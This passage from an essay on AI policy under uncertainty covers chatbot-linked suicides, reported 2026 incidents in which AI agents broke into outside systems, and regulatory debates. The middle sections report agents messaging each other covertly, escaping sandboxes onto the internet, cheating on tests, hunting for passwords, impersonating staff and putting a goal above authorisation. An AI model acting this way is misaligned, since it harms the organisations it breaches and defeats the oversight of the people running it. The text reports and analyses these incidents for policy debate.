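The cause is less certain when someone dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old. A count of such deaths cannot show that chatbots cause them. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and at the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect. What the chatbot wrote is much better evidence about a particular death, and a court can examine it. Some safeguards, such as directing a user in crisis to a helpline, are so easy to add that even weak evidence justifies them.

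Courts can also make companies pay for harm, which gives companies a reason to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues warn that liability may work poorly for AI, because victims often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice and several companies may share responsibility. Liability works worst for catastrophes. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so if a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. A government that wants companies to take such risks seriously therefore has to take precautions while the danger is still uncertain.

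### AI agents that broke into outside systems

AI-enabled hacking used to be one of the uncertain harms. In 2026, several companies discovered that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the best-documented case, which began when it tested the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but since May some had been leaving one another messages on an internal server and finding ways onto the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July without understanding what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July they had a new message board. Many of the agents were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed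 on the board were ones that no model had ever solved. There were 198 such tasks among the 898 in the test. Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers.

Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations because a mistake had left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that Google made a similar mistake in May, when its evaluators gave a fictional target a web address that matched a real company's. Google's model Gemini then guessed its way into one company's system and used passwords from a public website to enter two others.

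An OpenAI agent also got around the controls on an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was doing research at the time, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, so this incident is harder to blame on a hacking test. In Spain, a company told the data protection authority that an AI agent had logged into its network, found a flaw and used it to change personal records.

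In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave about 40 agents an impossible task. The agents had to obtain the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. AndreyEx's Russian-language *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents probed Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one.

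| Case | Who established it | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face, with outside investigators | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data and staff messaging credentials |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
| Google's test | Google | Unauthorised access to three companies |
| Australian Medicare statistics | OpenAI notified the government, and the prime minister confirmed it | An agent opened non-public files and wrote files to a server; no sign that it reached patient records |
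| Spanish company | The company itself; the regulator has still to analyse its report | Altered personal records and copied invoice data |
| Epoch AI | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, which could not confirm which models took part | More than 200 attempts to reach confidential test logs |

This list is certainly incomplete. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by the start of October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, though it is unclear what counts as a breach. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 user-uploaded images on public websites, and that the company cannot work out whose they were.

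Most of what people know about these cases comes from the companies responsible. Australia heard from OpenAI only on 10 September, three months after the company detected the activity. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the earlier weeks, when OpenAI missed several warning signs. The company's own technical report describes these signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

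### What the break-ins show about larger risks

None of these cases was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they wrote that current systems lacked the abilities to cause such a loss. OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but the alert that led it to the attack came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message appeared on 12 May. One team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with the server in July did not know about the message board.

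The agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but expected the grading program to check how they had found them. It did not, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but put the goal first. The lack of hostile purpose is only partly reassuring, because it means a hard task, persistence and a security gap can be enough to produce an attack on strangers.

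It is hard to say how often this would happen in ordinary use. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8%. If each of Anthropic's three break-ins came from a single run, the rate in the 141,000 runs it reviewed was almost 4,000 times lower. The difference probably has more to do with the tests than with the models, so little can be inferred from either rate about agents at work in an office.

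A manager at a security company argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* that these were failures of infrastructure as much as of AI, because instructions cannot make up for a gap in the barriers around a model. He is right about the tests that companies left connected to the internet by mistake, where the remedy is ordinary prevention through better engineering. But OpenAI's agents found new ways out after the company closed the first ones, so engineers may have to keep finding weaknesses before the agents do.

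Amodei goes much further, writing in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents behaving in the same way could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incidents support his assumption about behaviour but not his timetable, which depends on how fast the agents' abilities grow and how well defenders respond. People may also be too quick to blame AI for failures. When computer problems hit American airlines and banks in November, an official repeated a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible, but investigators found ordinary technical faults and no evidence of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

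The break-ins therefore give governments good reason to require better containment and faster reporting. They are a weaker reason to ban superintelligence, because people repaired the damage and nobody is known to have been hurt.

### The evidence dilemma

AI models improve from month to month, while researchers need longer to measure their effects and legislators often take years to pass a law. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

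Early rules can become outdated. Some, such as California's, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing when they answer a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence is scarce. Researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do or explain why it produces a particular answer. Companies know about problems they do not disclose. If a company stops to test its product, a competitor may release one sooner, and other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong.

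Waiting may not bring better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. If that trend continues, regulators could have less reliable test results in two years than they do now.

### Whether governments should wait for more evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to list the risks, find out how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies and work out which conditions each would suit. This is sensible advice about bans and other costly rules that are hard to reverse.

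Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make evidence harder to get. They call the four goals "unworkably vague" and argue that the existing evidence is biased in ways that make AI look safer than it is. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms, such as subtle prejudice in a model's choice of words, are harder to measure than others. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics those companies have funded.

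A good record can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke up on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues think the earlier successes made engineers too confident. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a 25% chance of disaster on each launch would still survive nine launches about 7.5% of the time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, including a register of powerful models,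 independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and prompt incident reports.

The Australian case supports them. If OpenAI had been required to report incidents promptly, it would have told the government about the agent months earlier, with little burden on the company. Casper and colleagues also point out that companies have a reason to avoid writing down dangers, because a lawyer may later use the documents against them. A legal duty to record risks would weaken that excuse.

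Supporters of reporting laws may be too confident that evidence will lead to action. British officials had good reports on asbestos decades before the government banned it. A reporting law is more likely to help if legislators decide in advance what they will do if the reported harms reach a certain severity. Otherwise, companies can respond to each report by asking for more research while the harm continues.

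Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 co-authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. A note was later added that some had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have been told about those ties, but they do not weaken the argument for caution about costly rules.

### The California report on the cost of inaction

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, called for policy based on empirical evidence, and commissioned a report from academics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published the following June, argues that policymakers should draw evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as records of harm, because nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

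That comparison makes forecasts about AI look more reliable than they are. Physicists could predict what a bomb would do because they had a well-tested theory, but nobody has one for how advanced AI will behave. Bommasani and Singer's group admit that experts looking at the same evidence disagree by decades about when the worst harms might come.

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their main example of the harm inaction can cause. Its designers built it for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student released a program that was meant to count the connected machines, and it disrupted between 5% and 10% of them within a day. The courts convicted him, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time businesses and the public depended on the network, they were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments have only a limited time to shape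 a technology easily. They write that if the people who fear the most extreme risks from AI are right, the costs of inaction now are "extremely high".

The internet example is persuasive about security but may not generalise. An official who had tried to fix the design in 1988 might have chosen badly, and the open design that made the network insecure also helped it grow. The conclusion about extreme risks is conditional, and its authors say they do not know whether the condition is true. One could argue just as logically that if those fears are mistaken, the losses from a long ban would be extremely large.

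In practice, the California report recommends much the same measures as Casper and colleagues: disclosure, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers agree on, also favours more transparency and reporting by developers. The two sides disagree mainly about substantive rules, and neither has said exactly how much evidence would justify one.

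### When delay multiplies the harm

Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, such as power grids and financial markets. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use it to argue that the damage from regulating too late often grows differently from the burdens of regulating too early. When a harm spreads from one system to another, the damage from delay multiplies, while the burdens of acting early, such as extra safeguards after a worrying test, usually just add up. Pandemic lockdowns, for example, do the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it.

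Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs £10 million a month and doubles every four months, reaching £80 million a month after a year. A rule would stop the growth but not reduce the fraud, and complying with it would cost £20 million a month. Officials are unsure whether the fraud is growing. If they wait a year, they will find out, and will adopt the rule only if it is.

| Total cost over two years | If the fraud is growing | If it is steady |
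|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | £720 million | £720 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | About £1,604 million | £240 million |

Acting now saves about £884 million if the fraud is growing and wastes £480 million if it is not. To minimise expected cost, the government should act if it thinks the chance of growth is above about 35%. If it could repeal an unnecessary rule after a year, the waste would fall to £240 million and the threshold to about 21%. But once the rule is in force, steady fraud could mean either that the rule is working or that it was unnecessary. Officials might have to look at countries without the rule to find out.

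On this reasoning, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support acting before the evidence is complete, without a special precautionary rule. Kolt and colleagues limit the claim to risks likely to spread quickly, and it fails under several conditions.

- *The harm stops growing by itself.* Nothing doubles forever. After five years, the fraud in the example would cost over £300 billion a month, more than the whole British economy produces. If the harm is already near its natural limit, waiting costs much less than the early figures suggest.
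- *The rule's costs multiply too.* If a rule slows medical research, each discovery that arrives late may delay others that depend on it. A rule that shuts out new companies may also leave less competition for years.
- *The rule does not slow the harm.* Fraudsters may use a model from another country, in which case acting early adds a cost and saves little.
- *Late action works just as well.* If engineers can repair a fault everywhere at once, the government loses little by waiting until it appears.

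Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to essential services. The Hugging Face attack is a small example of the pattern they fear, since each agent that found a way onto the internet could tell the others. An AI system that works alone, scheduling appointments for one hospital, is much less likely to spread a failure.

### Resilience as an alternative

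The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject precaution as a basis for AI policy. In a passage of *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that Casper and colleagues quote, they argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving people time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, and favour measures that would help however AI develops. For example, defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in software before criminals do, and governments can fund better protection for essential services.

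Resilience has an advantage over restrictions on models because it protects people from models that a government does not know about or cannot control, including those anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those companies' security. Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as a useful addition to other safeguards, since some failures will get past any set of rules.

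But organisations do not become resilient just because they need to be. According to IBM figures that AI Central quotes, 92% of organisations that suffered an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, and the share of breached organisations with no policy on AI rose from 63% to 68% in a year. Defences also have to keep improving. If new security measures cut a harm by 90% but it kept doubling every four months, it would return to its old level in about 13 months.

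The main objection to resilience is that it assumes people can recover from the harm. A bank can refund a stolen deposit, and Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but nobody could rebuild after human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that good defences also make such a disaster less likely, by stopping small failures from growing into larger ones. This is plausible for an attack that spreads from system to system and leaves defenders time to respond, but less plausible for an AI capable enough to disable the defences first. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will build such an AI soon, so their case against precaution depends on a forecast about AI, although they think forecasts of catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.
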